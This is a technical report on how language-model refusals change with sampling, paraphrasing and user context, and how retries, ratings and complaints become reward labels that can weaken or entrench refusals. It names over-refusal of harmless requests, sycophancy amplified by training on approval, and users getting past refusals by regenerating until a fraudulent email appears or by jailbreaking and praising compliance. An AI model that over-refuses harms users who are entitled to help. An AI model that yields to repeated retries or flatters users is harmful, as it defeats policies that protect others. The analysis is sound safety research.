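A provider can reduce the role of chance by lowering the temperature, as Larsen recommends for safety-critical uses. This also makes the model's other responses less varied, which is a drawback in creative writing. Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding to keep refusals stable without losing that variety.

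The method works because a model's internal state usually determines whether it will refuse before it writes anything. A simple classifier that read each model's internal activity at the end of the prompt could predict which prompts the model would refuse under greedy decoding. Given one refused and one answered prompt, it identified the refused one more than 99% of the time. Random sampling mostly changes the wording of the refusal. For harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 cut the share of samples with a standard opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" from 73% to 47%, but the share that were refusals of any kind fell only from 96% to 93%.

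In refusal-gated decoding, the software first writes a draft by greedy decoding and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the draft stops matching, usually within two or three tokens, the software discards it and samples a response at the normal temperature. If the draft still matches when it ends, the user receives the draft. Greedy decoding gives nearly the same result each time, so a user who regenerates a refusal will normally get the same one again.

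At a temperature of 2.0, this raised the share of samples that kept the refusal from 92% to 98% on average. The share of refused prompts that a model answered at least once in ten samples fell from 15–38% to 2–12%. At a temperature of 1.0, that share fell from 3–17% to 1–10%. Responses to prompts the model did not refuse took only 2–4% longer. Most remaining failures occurred because a refusal began in an unusual way that was not on the list.

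The method preserves over-refusals as well as justified refusals. At a temperature of 2.0, it lowered the answer rate on prompts that called for an answer by 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling, depending on the model and test set. A programmer whose harmless question is refused would otherwise have a fair chance of getting an answer by clicking regenerate, but with this method has to reword the question or complain. A provider that makes refusals more stable should therefore check more carefully that they are correct.

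A separate classifier can also screen requests. Howard and colleagues tested several by sending every flagged request to greedy decoding. Two of the classifiers preserved refusals about as well as the new method, but they also flagged many requests that the model would have answered, up to 77% in one test set. The model could still answer those requests, but without the variety of normal sampling. Some providers also run a classifier on the response as the model writes it, which can stop the response partway. A retry has to pass the same classifier.

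### Rewording a request and adding context

Models can also react to changes in wording that make no difference to what the user wants. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested this with 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones. They generated five paraphrases of each and removed those that strayed too far from the original meaning, hardly changed the wording or fell outside a set range of risk scores. This left 10,724 prompts. Nine models responded to each prompt once at a temperature of 0, so nearly all of the variation came from wording.

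Two older models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, refused about 60% of these harmless prompts. The other seven refused 2% to 8%. For each refusal, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They gave each pair a "confusion" score based on how differently the model processed the two prompts, for example in the probabilities it assigned to their words. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals had high confusion scores, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often and still differ greatly in consistency.

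That conclusion is plausible, but the score is doubtful evidence for it. The score rises as the two prompts become less alike, so a high value could mean that the model contradicted itself or that the closest accepted prompt was a poor paraphrase. The score also does not measure how likely a user is to get an answer by rewording a refused request. A more direct measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which a model accepts some versions and refuses others.

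Whether a model refuses can also depend on who is asking. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports conversations in which three simulated users asked models directly about the same 38 topics. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused in 34 of these 114 conversations (30%). It refused all three users on only three topics (nine refusals). The other 25 refusals must cover at least 13 topics on which the model refused one or two users and responded to the rest. Each user had only one conversation per topic, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

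Adding honest context differs from paraphrasing because it changes the request. Suppose a chatbot's policy protects other people's medical information. Someone asks it to explain a named patient's test results, receives a refusal, and then says that they are the patient. The refusal was reasonable given the information in the first message, and an answer is reasonable now. The programmer who asked how to kill a process can also add context by explaining that the process is a frozen program. In that case the first response was an over-refusal, and the explanation only helps the model correct it.

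The model usually can't check what users say about themselves, and a false explanation looks the same in the log as a true one. How much weight the explanation should carry depends on what would happen if it were false. Interpreting test results for someone who lied about their reasons does little harm, but no stated purpose would justify writing the fraudulent bank email. Zheng and colleagues found that reward models can also take a stated motive into account.

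A developer reviewing a log can judge a reworded request by checking whether the policy allows it with its new wording and context. If it does, the model was right to help the second time, regardless of its first response. If the user changed only the phrasing, the policy should give the same result for both versions, so a different decision points to an error in one of the responses.

### How often users retry or reword

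The available figures come from conversation logs and cover follow-up messages of every kind. None of them separates what users do after a refusal from the rest, so it is not known how often users retry or reword a refused request.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) comes closest to measuring how users respond to refusals. It uses two collections of conversations: WildChat, from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from Chatbot Arena. From each collection, the researchers sampled 1,000 responses that drew a negative reaction in the user's next message, 1,000 that drew a positive one and 1,000 at random. Refusals made up under 1% of the WildChat responses and about 2.5% of the LMSYS responses. The share was about the same whether the user reacted negatively or positively, and Liu and colleagues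 conclude that users mostly react to unsatisfactory answers rather than to refusals.

This seems to conflict with the low ratings refusals receive when people have to score them. Each WildChat group contained fewer than ten refusals, too few to settle the matter, because a doubling could easily go unnoticed. The LMSYS groups had about 25 refusals each, enough that a doubling would probably have shown up. But the method only detects reactions that users put into words, so it misses people who click the regenerate button or leave.

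Refusals are also much more common in some kinds of conversation. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched 450 WildChat conversations about programming for statements such as "I don't have access to". In 31% of the conversations, the model said at least once that it could not do something. The researchers labelled these conversations to study mistaken beliefs about what chatbots can do, so the figure is not a general rate. It also counts whole conversations, which give the model several chances to refuse, whereas Liu and colleagues counted single responses.

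Negative follow-ups in general are fairly common. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort follow-up messages in WildChat and classed about 17% as negative, for example because the user pointed out an error. About 82% were neutral, mostly new requests unrelated to the previous response. The researchers also noticed that some users objected when the model correctly refused a sensitive question.

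Automatic classifiers can miss many user reactions, however. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and marked every message in which the user reacted to the previous response, including attempts to rephrase the request. A language model given instructions and examples found only 36% of these messages. Rewording rates measured with a similar classifier could therefore be far too low.

Users can reword a request to refine a result, so even an accurate count of reworded requests would not show how many had failed. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) found that 44% of chat users in a creative design tool reworded their requests, compared with 33% of people who used the gallery search. Gallery users usually reworded because the results were irrelevant, while chat users mostly wanted to adjust a result they had seen, for example to make an image bluer. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration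 Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, by Mysore, Das and colleagues, similarly describes people who adjust the style, ask questions or add material during a writing session.

Leaving the chat is also an ambiguous signal. In the same design tool, people who left the chat and then exported their work appeared in the data as a new session, so the company counted them as having given up.

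Follow-up prompts are some evidence of failure. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot project in which people reported on their own conversations with language models, 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up. Participants reported a failure in 30% of these, compared with 12% of conversations with a single prompt. About four in five reported failures therefore occurred in conversations with a follow-up. But 70% of conversations with a follow-up had no reported failure, so a developer who treated every follow-up as a complaint would usually be wrong. One participant rated a conversation four out of five after writing 16 follow-ups.

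A company with complete logs could directly measure whether users retry more often after over-refusals than after justified refusals. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), from the chatbot company Chai, used a retry rate, defined as the share of responses that users regenerate at least once. A company could calculate this rate separately for each kind of refusal. If the rates were equal, developers could not use retries as training labels to distinguish the two.

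## How retries, ratings and complaints become training labels

Conversation logs contain clicks and messages, but training requires labels. Someone at the company has to decide how to turn each click or message into a label, and the same refusal can be labeled good or bad depending on that decision.

| Record in the log | Label a developer can give it | Loss that uses the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Good or bad | Binary cross-entropy or KTO |
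| A regeneration | Bad for the regenerated response, good for all others | Binary cross-entropy or KTO |
| A discarded response and the one the user kept | The kept response is the better of the two | Bradley-Terry or DPO |
| A complaint or thanks in the next message | A level of satisfaction | Ordinal regression |

### One refusal and 100 users

Suppose 100 users ask for the fraudulent bank email and the model at first refuses each one, as its policy requires. Ninety accept the refusal. The other ten keep clicking regenerate, and each discards four refusals and keeps the fifth response, which contains the email. The log now holds 130 refusals and ten fraudulent emails. Under the policy, the refusals are good and the emails are bad.

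A developer who labels regenerated responses bad and all others good gets 90 refusals labeled good, 40 refusals labeled bad and ten emails labeled good. A developer who pairs each discarded response with the one the user kept gets 40 comparisons, and the email is preferred in all of them. If the developer uses only ratings, and only the ten persistent users rate anything, every rated refusal is labeled bad. Only the first dataset includes the 90 people who accepted the refusal.

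### Training on good and bad labels

Binary labels suit products because users produce them in passing. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, point out that a click or a like concerns a single response, whereas a comparison requires the user to read several. A reward model can learn from such labels with binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the label, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and p is the probability the reward model gives to "good". The loss is largest for confident mistakes. If the label is 0, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3, while a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of only 0.1.

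If the 130 refusals have the same wording, the reward model cannot distinguish the accepted ones from the discarded ones. Its loss is lowest when it predicts the share of good labels, which is 90 out of 130, or 0.69. For the email it predicts 1.0. Reinforcement learning on these scores would therefore push the model towards writing the email, even though nine in ten users accepted the refusal.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, skip the reward model and adjust the policy model directly on good and bad labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who described how people weigh gains and losses. The loss is:

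λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a good response

λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a bad response

The central quantity is r = log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)], where π(a|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response a to request x, and π_ref(a|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy made before this training. A positive r means the response has become more likely. The baseline z₀ measures how far the model has moved from the copy overall. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples.

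At the start of training, r and z₀ are zero, so with equal weights every label pulls equally hard. In the example, 90 labels pull the probability of refusing up and 40 pull it down, a net upward pull of 50. Ten labels pull the probability of the email up. But the model already refuses about 93% of the time, so a refusal has little room to become more likely. If the model can give only these two responses, the pull on the odds of refusing is 50 × 0.07, or about 3.6, upwards and 10 × 0.93, or about 9.3, downwards. The first update therefore makes the email more likely, as the reward model would.

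Weighting the labels can make this worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. The example has 100 good labels and 40 bad ones, so each bad label would count between 1.7 and 2.5 times as much as a good one. At 2.5 times, the 40 discarded refusals outweigh the 90 accepted ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving bad examples even more weight. This makes sense if the bad labels are on toxic responses, but in the example they are all on refusals.

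In the researchers' experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO, a method that learns from pairs, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. They mostly used existing comparisons, splitting each pair into one good and one bad example. With one model, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples. A log with many complaints and little praise may therefore be enough to train on, although these tests can't show whether users' complaints are fair.

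### Training on a discarded and a kept response

When a user regenerates a response and keeps the new one, a developer can treat the two as a comparison. The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response depends on the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss for a reward model:

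loss = −log σ(s(x, k) − s(x, d))

Here, s is the reward model's score, k is the kept response and d is the discarded one. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a user prefers k is 50%. If k scores one point higher, the chance rises to 73%, as in the earlier example of the strict and lenient providers.

All 40 comparisons favour the email, so widening the gap between the two scores always lowers this loss a little more. The final gap therefore depends on when training stops and on what else is in the data. If the developer had also shown both responses to the 90 other users, and they had all chosen the refusal, the data would contain 90 comparisons favouring the refusal and 40 favouring the email. The best fit would then score the refusal 0.8 points higher than the email.

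The pairs also give more weight to users who retry more, as if more people had agreed. Ten people produced 40 comparisons because each discarded four refusals. If the model had refused more reliably and each person had succeeded only on the 20th try, they would have produced 190. The requests that a model refuses most consistently can therefore generate the most evidence against refusing, provided that users keep trying until they succeed. Using one pair per user would remove this effect, but it would still leave out the 90 who never clicked.

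DPO, or direct preference optimization, applies the same idea to the policy model without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the original model. The best solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Turning this equation round expresses the reward as β times the logarithm of the change in probability, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

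loss = −log σ(β log[π(k|x) / π_ref(k|x)] − β log[π(d|x) / π_ref(d|x)])

The symbols mean the same as before, except that β now sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Each update makes the kept response more likely relative to the discarded one, and the effect is strongest when the model currently ranks the discarded response higher.

When β is small, a modest preference in the loss can mean a large change in behaviour. With β at 0.1, a predicted preference of 73% for the email means that its odds against the refusal have risen by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The odds in the example began at 10 to 130, so a model that could give only these two responses would now write the email more than 99.9% of the time. Real training mixes in many other examples and usually stops well before it fits any one pair this closely, but the change can still be large.

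DPO and KTO also handle conflicting labels differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when most people prefer one response and a minority prefer the other, a model trained with DPO can end up more likely to give the minority's choice if the original model strongly favoured it. Under equal weights, a KTO update moves the model towards the majority's choice. KTO also gives little weight to examples that are far out of line with the model's current behaviour, some of which are probably mislabelled. These properties help when most of the labels are right, but not if only the ten persistent users rate refusals, because then the labels all agree and are all wrong.

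DPO and Bradley-Terry also need two responses to the same request, which a reworded request does not provide. For example, a user might ask about a named patient's test results, be refused, and then explain that they are the patient. If a developer attaches both responses to the first message, the model learns to explain a named patient's results to anyone who asks. The developer can avoid this by keeping each response with the message it answered. The first refusal could still get a binary label, but labeling it bad would be unfair because the user had not yet said they were the patient.

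### Users who leave no label

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when most users do nothing. Its main example is copying. A copied response is probably good, but an uncopied one may be bad or may have satisfied a user who only wanted to read it. How likely a satisfied user is to act also depends on the type of response. People often copy a factual answer into a document but rarely copy part of a casual conversation.

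The ImplicitRM method models observed feedback as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the response and T is 1 if the user is someone who acts on responses they like. A user copies a response only if both are 1. If the user doesn't copy it, there are three possibilities: they liked it but did not act, disliked it but would have acted on a better one, or disliked it and would not have acted either way. ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each case and uses these probabilities to weight the reward model's training, so responses that aren't copied are not automatically treated as disliked.

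Users hardly ever have a reason to copy a refusal, so not copying one is almost no evidence that they disliked it. Suppose 90% of users find a refusal acceptable, 1% of those satisfied users copy it, and no dissatisfied users do. Among the users who don't copy it, the share who find it acceptable is still about 90%. If 60% of satisfied users copied it, that share would drop to 78%, and not copying would be some evidence of dislike. A developer who treats every uncopied response as bad would label nearly all refusals bad.

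Wang and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right training objective if its estimated probabilities are correct. They tested it on existing collections of labelled responses, hiding some labels to simulate silent users. In a real log, the probabilities for refusals are hard to estimate correctly because the developer can see only how often users copy. If the copy rate for a refusal is 0.9%, it could be that 90% of users accept it and 1% of those copy it, or that 1% accept it and 90% of those copy it. To tell these cases apart, the developer would need outside evidence, such as a survey of people who received refusals.

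### Chai Research's retry labels

In 2023, Chai Research trained reward models on retries from its app, which offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. According to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, the company collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot response. For each response, it recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user regenerated it and any star rating. It labelled regenerated responses unsatisfactory and all others acceptable. It also tried labels based on whether the conversation continued, and others based on star ratings.

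Chai's chatbot, a version of the open GPT-J 6B model fine-tuned on novels, wrote four responses at every turn, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. Chai did not use the reward models to retrain the chatbot. With 12 million training examples, a reward model trained on retry labels made conversations in live tests 21% longer than they were without a reward model. One trained on whether the conversation continued made them 51% longer. With 1.5 million retry labels, the increase was 9%.

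A separate 30-day test compared groups of new users. The table shows the changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

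Retry labels did little to lengthen conversations here, but they brought more people back. The margin of error on the retention figures was about 4.5 points, so the advantage of combining both labels over using retry labels alone could be chance. The advantage of retry labels over continuation labels is less likely to be chance, so clicks on the regenerate button are evidently some indication of whether people enjoy a product.

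Star ratings were less useful. Chai asked users to rate 5% of responses, and 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. A reward model that predicted whether a response would get at least three stars made conversations 10% longer, while one that predicted four stars made no clear difference. Chai concluded that avoiding bad responses mattered more than finding the best ones.

None of these tests measured refusals or safety, and a chatbot fine-tuned on novels to play characters probably refused very little. If a chatbot does refuse, using a reward model to choose among four responses could weaken its refusals without any retraining. Suppose the chatbot writes the bank email 20% of the time and refuses otherwise. If the reward model always scores the email above a refusal, the user receives the email whenever at least one of the four responses contains it, which happens 59% of the time.

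Continuation labels would penalize refusals more than retry labels do. In its simplest version, Chai's continuation label marks a response as good if the user replies to it. Any of the 90 people who accept the refusal and close the window without replying would therefore give it a bad label, whereas retry labels count them as satisfied. Retry labels can also be too favorable to refusals, because someone who retries after four refusals and gives up at the fifth leaves the fifth with a good label.

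### Complaints in the conversation

A complaint in words gives a developer more to work with than a click. Liu and colleagues, whose study of WildChat and LMSYS conversations found few refusals behind negative reactions, sorted users' follow-up messages into one positive category and four negative ones. They took the categories from earlier work by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend:

- **Rephrasing:** the user words the request differently to get a better response.
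- **Pointing out a problem without a correction:** the user says that the response was wrong.
- **Pointing out a problem with a correction:** the user also says how to fix it.
- **Asking for clarification:** the user asks for information that the response left out.

In all four categories, the previous response becomes a negative example. The label is the same whether the user rewords a request that should not have been refused, tries to disguise a forbidden one, or adds the detail that makes an answer appropriate.

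The labels also contain many errors. The automatic classifier missed most of the reactions in the conversations that the researchers had marked by hand, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were reactions to the previous response. People found the task difficult too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, two annotators scored 0.74 when they only had to choose between positive, negative and neither, and 0.60 with the full set of categories.

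Praise can also be biased against refusals. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than other requests. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In the LMSYS data, many praised responses came from jailbreaking attempts, in which users try to manipulate a model into breaking its own rules. Some of these users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who discards every complaint and trains only on praise would therefore still reward some responses that should have been refusals.

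Liu and colleagues then tested whether training on such reactions improves a model. One approach used KTO to encourage responses that drew praise and discourage those that drew complaints. In the others, the researchers trained two older models with 7 billion parameters to imitate new responses from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini answered random requests, requests whose original response had drawn a complaint, or those same requests with the complaint included. The table shows the results for training on WildChat. The researchers tested the models on MT-Bench's 80 short questions and on 500 longer, harder ones from WildBench. Higher scores are better on both, and WildBench scores can be negative.

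| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New responses that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

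Training with KTO on users' reactions helped Mistral a great deal, but it barely changed Vicuna's score on the short questions in MT-Bench and lowered its score on the harder ones in WildBench. With LMSYS conversations, Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed the same and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Training on responses written using the user's complaint gave the best MT-Bench results but did worse on WildBench than training on responses written without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

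The new responses led to gains largely because GPT-4o-mini is a better model than the ones in the logs. Responses to random requests were enough to produce most of these gains, so the table only weakly supports the idea that complaints show where a model needs to improve. Neither benchmark was designed to test whether a model refuses the right requests, so a developer could see a higher MT-Bench score after training on complaints and miss a change in refusals.

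### Graded satisfaction in WildReward

*WildReward* (February 2026) is a reward model that researchers at Tsinghua University trained on follow-up messages in WildChat. In a first sample of 10,000 follow-ups, about 1% were positive and 17% were negative, so a simple split into good and bad would have produced mostly negative labels. The researchers had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sort the follow-ups into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral or unclear, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

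To recover some approval from the neutral group, they then relabelled a message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns of the same conversation. This added about 12,310 examples. They left out the remaining neutral messages. The final dataset had about 186,000 examples, labelled from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction.

Ordinal regression uses the order of these labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For each example, the reward model answers three yes-or-no questions: is the label above 1, above 2 and above 3? The loss adds up the cross-entropy of the answers:

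loss = −Σ [I(y > j) log P(y > j) + (1 − I(y > j)) log(1 − P(y > j))], for j = 1, 2, 3

Here y is the label, I(y > j) is 1 if the label is above j and 0 otherwise, and P(y > j) is the probability the reward model gives to "yes". The final score is 1 plus the three probabilities. If they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the response scores 2.4. A refusal labeled 1 counts as a "no" to all three questions, so an angry reply lowers all three probabilities.

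The labels reflect gpt-oss-120b's judgment as well as users' opinions. When a user's follow-up was unclear, the model's instructions allowed it to assess the response directly, marking a high-quality one as positive engagement and a misleading, wrong or unsafe one as rejection. The researchers also dropped responses shorter than ten words, which removed many refusals, such as the eight-word "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

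### The 572 corrected labels

Because some users had objected to correct refusals, the researchers added a step called refusal validation. For every response with a negative label, gpt-oss-120b checked whether the model had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful or sensitive. The researchers treated complaints about refusals of such requests as unjustified, but kept the negative label when the request was harmless, since the refusal had been a mistake. This step corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

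To measure the effect of each step, the researchers retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without that step. They tested the retrained models on RM-Bench, where a reward model scores two responses to a request and should score the better one higher. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Accuracy where refusing was right | Accuracy where answering was right |
|---|---|---|
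| Full method | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without refusal validation | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the recovered approval | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrected labels, the reward model scored the harmful answer above the refusal in more than 70% of cases. It had learned a strong bias against refusals from what users wrote. The scores for general chat, mathematics and programming changed by about one point or less, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the bias.

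The correction raised accuracy on harmful requests by 62 points when the dataset included the recovered approval, but by only 29 points when it did not. The paper describes the comparison both as leaving out the 572 examples and as restoring their negative labels. Restoring the negative labels would be a harsher test, because it adds wrong labels as well as removing right ones. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so it's unclear how much the figures would vary by chance, but a drop from 90% to 28% is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs.

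### Why so few labels matter

The 572 corrected labels cover a tiny share of the dataset but probably a large share of its refusals. If refusals were as rare in the 186,000 examples as in the WildChat responses that Liu and colleagues sampled (under 1%), the dataset contained fewer than 1,860 of them, and the correction affected at least three in ten. People rate refusals poorly, so few of the others are likely to have had positive labels, and the corrected examples may have been almost the only evidence in the dataset that a refusal can be right.

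The errors were also all in the same direction, and they fell on responses that share a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". A reward model can lower its loss by associating these phrases with low ratings, and it will then apply that association to new requests. If 572 labels had been wrong at random, the errors would have been spread across recipes, essays and computer code, and their effects would mostly have cancelled out.

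Small changes in score can also reverse many comparisons. In about half of its decisions on RM-Bench, WildReward scored the two responses less than 0.2 points apart on a scale from 1 to 4. Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, so slightly lowering the score of every refusal can make many correct decisions wrong.

Pan and colleagues describe this kind of error more generally, using two error rates for each response. μ is the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν is the chance that a bad response gets a good one. Many data-cleaning methods assume that these rates are the same for every response. In WildReward's data, the rate is close to zero for most responses and very high for justified refusals, so a developer who applied an average rate of 0.3% would change almost nothing.

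Their method uses a small set of carefully checked labels to estimate the two error rates, μ and ν, for each response. It then replaces an observed label r (1 or 0) with (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). The 100 users' retry labels are wrong for 40 of the 130 refusals, so μ is 0.31. The other rate, ν, does not matter for these refusals and can be set to zero. Each good label then counts as 1.44 and each bad one as 0, so the average is 1, the correct value for a justified refusal.

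The formula only works if μ and ν add up to less than one. When only the ten persistent users rate the refusals, every label is bad, μ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The same happens with the ten fraudulent emails, which all have good labels although they are all bad. No adjustment can recover the correct labels from ones that would be the same whether the response was good or bad. The developer has to get new labels from someone who knows the policy, as WildReward did with its check of refusals.

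Checking a random sample would probably not reveal the problem either. WildReward reports little noise in 100 examples inspected from the finished dataset. Even if all 572 labels were still wrong, a random sample of 100 would have had a nearly three-in-four chance of including none of them. A developer who wants to find such errors should sample the refusals separately.

### What the correction costs

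After the correction, WildReward scored a refusal above a helpful answer for 28% of the requests that should have been answered, up from 3%. A chatbot trained with this reward model could start to refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

A rough calculation suggests that this drawback arose because the correction mostly raised the reward model's score for refusing in general. If the difference between the scores for refusing and answering follows a bell curve of constant width across requests, the published accuracies imply that the correction shifted that difference toward refusing by about 1.9 standard deviations on harmful requests and about 1.3 on harmless ones. The larger shift on harmful requests means the reward model also got better at telling the two kinds apart.

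Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what people ask and how bad each mistake is. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the correction greatly reduces total mistakes. If one request in ten is harmful, the correction is worthwhile only when preferring a harmful answer is at least 3.6 times as bad as preferring a needless refusal. If one in a hundred is harmful, preferring a harmful answer must be at least 40 times as bad. Many developers would accept even that for fraud or weapons, but probably not for mild profanity. These figures assume that the harmless requests resemble those in the benchmark, but most everyday requests, such as one for a soup recipe, give a model no reason to refuse.

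The check itself might cause some of the problem. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b list broad subjects, such as violence, sexual content and illegal acts, and require it to treat a refusal as correct if the request is harmful or sensitive. A novelist's question about a murder or a patient's question about sexual health could count as sensitive, although most developers' policies allow an answer. The check would then turn a fair complaint about an over-refusal into evidence for refusing.

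The check also has no category for refusals where the model doesn't know the answer. When the tenant asks what the landlord said on the phone, the request is harmless and the model declines, so the response counts as a false refusal under the instructions. The tenant's complaint keeps its negative label, and the reward model learns to score an honest "I have no way of knowing" below a guess.

The researchers then trained the chatbot model Llama 3.1 8B, using the 8-billion-parameter WildReward or a smaller version to score its responses. In the better of two set-ups, the model wrote eight responses to each request, and DPO used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and writing, so the results don't show whether the chatbot's refusals changed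 along with the reward model's scores.

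## What training on user approval does to a model

A reward model that scores refusals too low affects users only once a developer trains a chatbot on its scores. How much less the chatbot then refuses depends on how often it refused before, how much more reward it gets for complying, and how strongly the training keeps it close to its original behaviour.

### How far a reward can shift refusals

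During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single request it is:

KL = Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

π(a) is the probability that the trained model gives response a, π₀(a) is the same probability for the original model, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the trained model often gives responses that the original almost never gave. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original.

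Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request 95% of the time. Complying earns 0.6 more reward than refusing, because users like it better, and the penalty weight β is 0.2. Switching to complying every time would raise the model's average reward by 0.57 but add a penalty of 0.60, leaving it slightly worse off. The model would do better overall by complying about half the time, since its reward would rise by 0.28 and the penalty would be only 0.17.

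The formula behind DPO gives the exact optimum by multiplying each response's original probability by e^(reward/β). The odds of complying therefore increase by a factor of e^(ΔR/β), where ΔR is how much more reward complying earns than refusing. In the example, the factor is e³, or about 20, which raises compliance from 5% to about 51%. The table shows the result for other starting compliance rates and penalties, with ΔR still at 0.6.

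| Compliance before training | After, β = 0.4 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 51% | 96% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 29% |

A model that hardly ever complies keeps most of its refusals unless the penalty is weak. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same result for sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user's false belief. If the original model is almost certain of its answer, training on a biased reward barely changes that answer.

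A developer can cancel the effect with a safety reward that subtracts 0.6 from every response that complies with the forbidden request. ΔR then becomes zero, and compliance returns to its starting rate of 5%. A developer who wants a lower rate has to subtract more.

Subtracting the average advantage can also fall short, because training favours the highest-scoring responses. Suppose half of the compliant responses earn 0.3 more than a refusal and the other half earn 0.9 more. The average advantage is still 0.6, but a penalty of 0.6 would leave compliance at 11%. The formula Shapira and colleagues derive for the smallest sufficient penalty gives 0.77.

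The penalty should apply only where the policy calls for a refusal. Applying it to every compliant response would also preserve over-refusals, which users' ratings might otherwise have corrected. Training therefore needs a way to recognise forbidden requests. Shapira and colleagues expect any such detector to be noisy, and warn that a model can learn to exploit its errors.

### What the calculation leaves out

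The formula describes where training would end if it found the best possible solution, but real training usually stops well before that. Training can also reinforce only responses the model produces. If a model complies once in a thousand attempts and writes eight responses to a request, there is a 99% chance that all eight are refusals, leaving no compliant response to reward.

The formula also treats each request separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so learning to comply with one request can improve or worsen its responses to others. The calculation has only two outcomes, so it omits partial compliance, which training will favour if it pleases users and the safety reward does not penalise it. Suppose a model starts with 90% refusals, 5% partial compliance and 5% full compliance, and that partial compliance earns 0.4 more than a refusal while the safety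 reward cancels the advantage of full compliance. With β at 0.2, partial compliance would rise to 28%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what information those responses contain.

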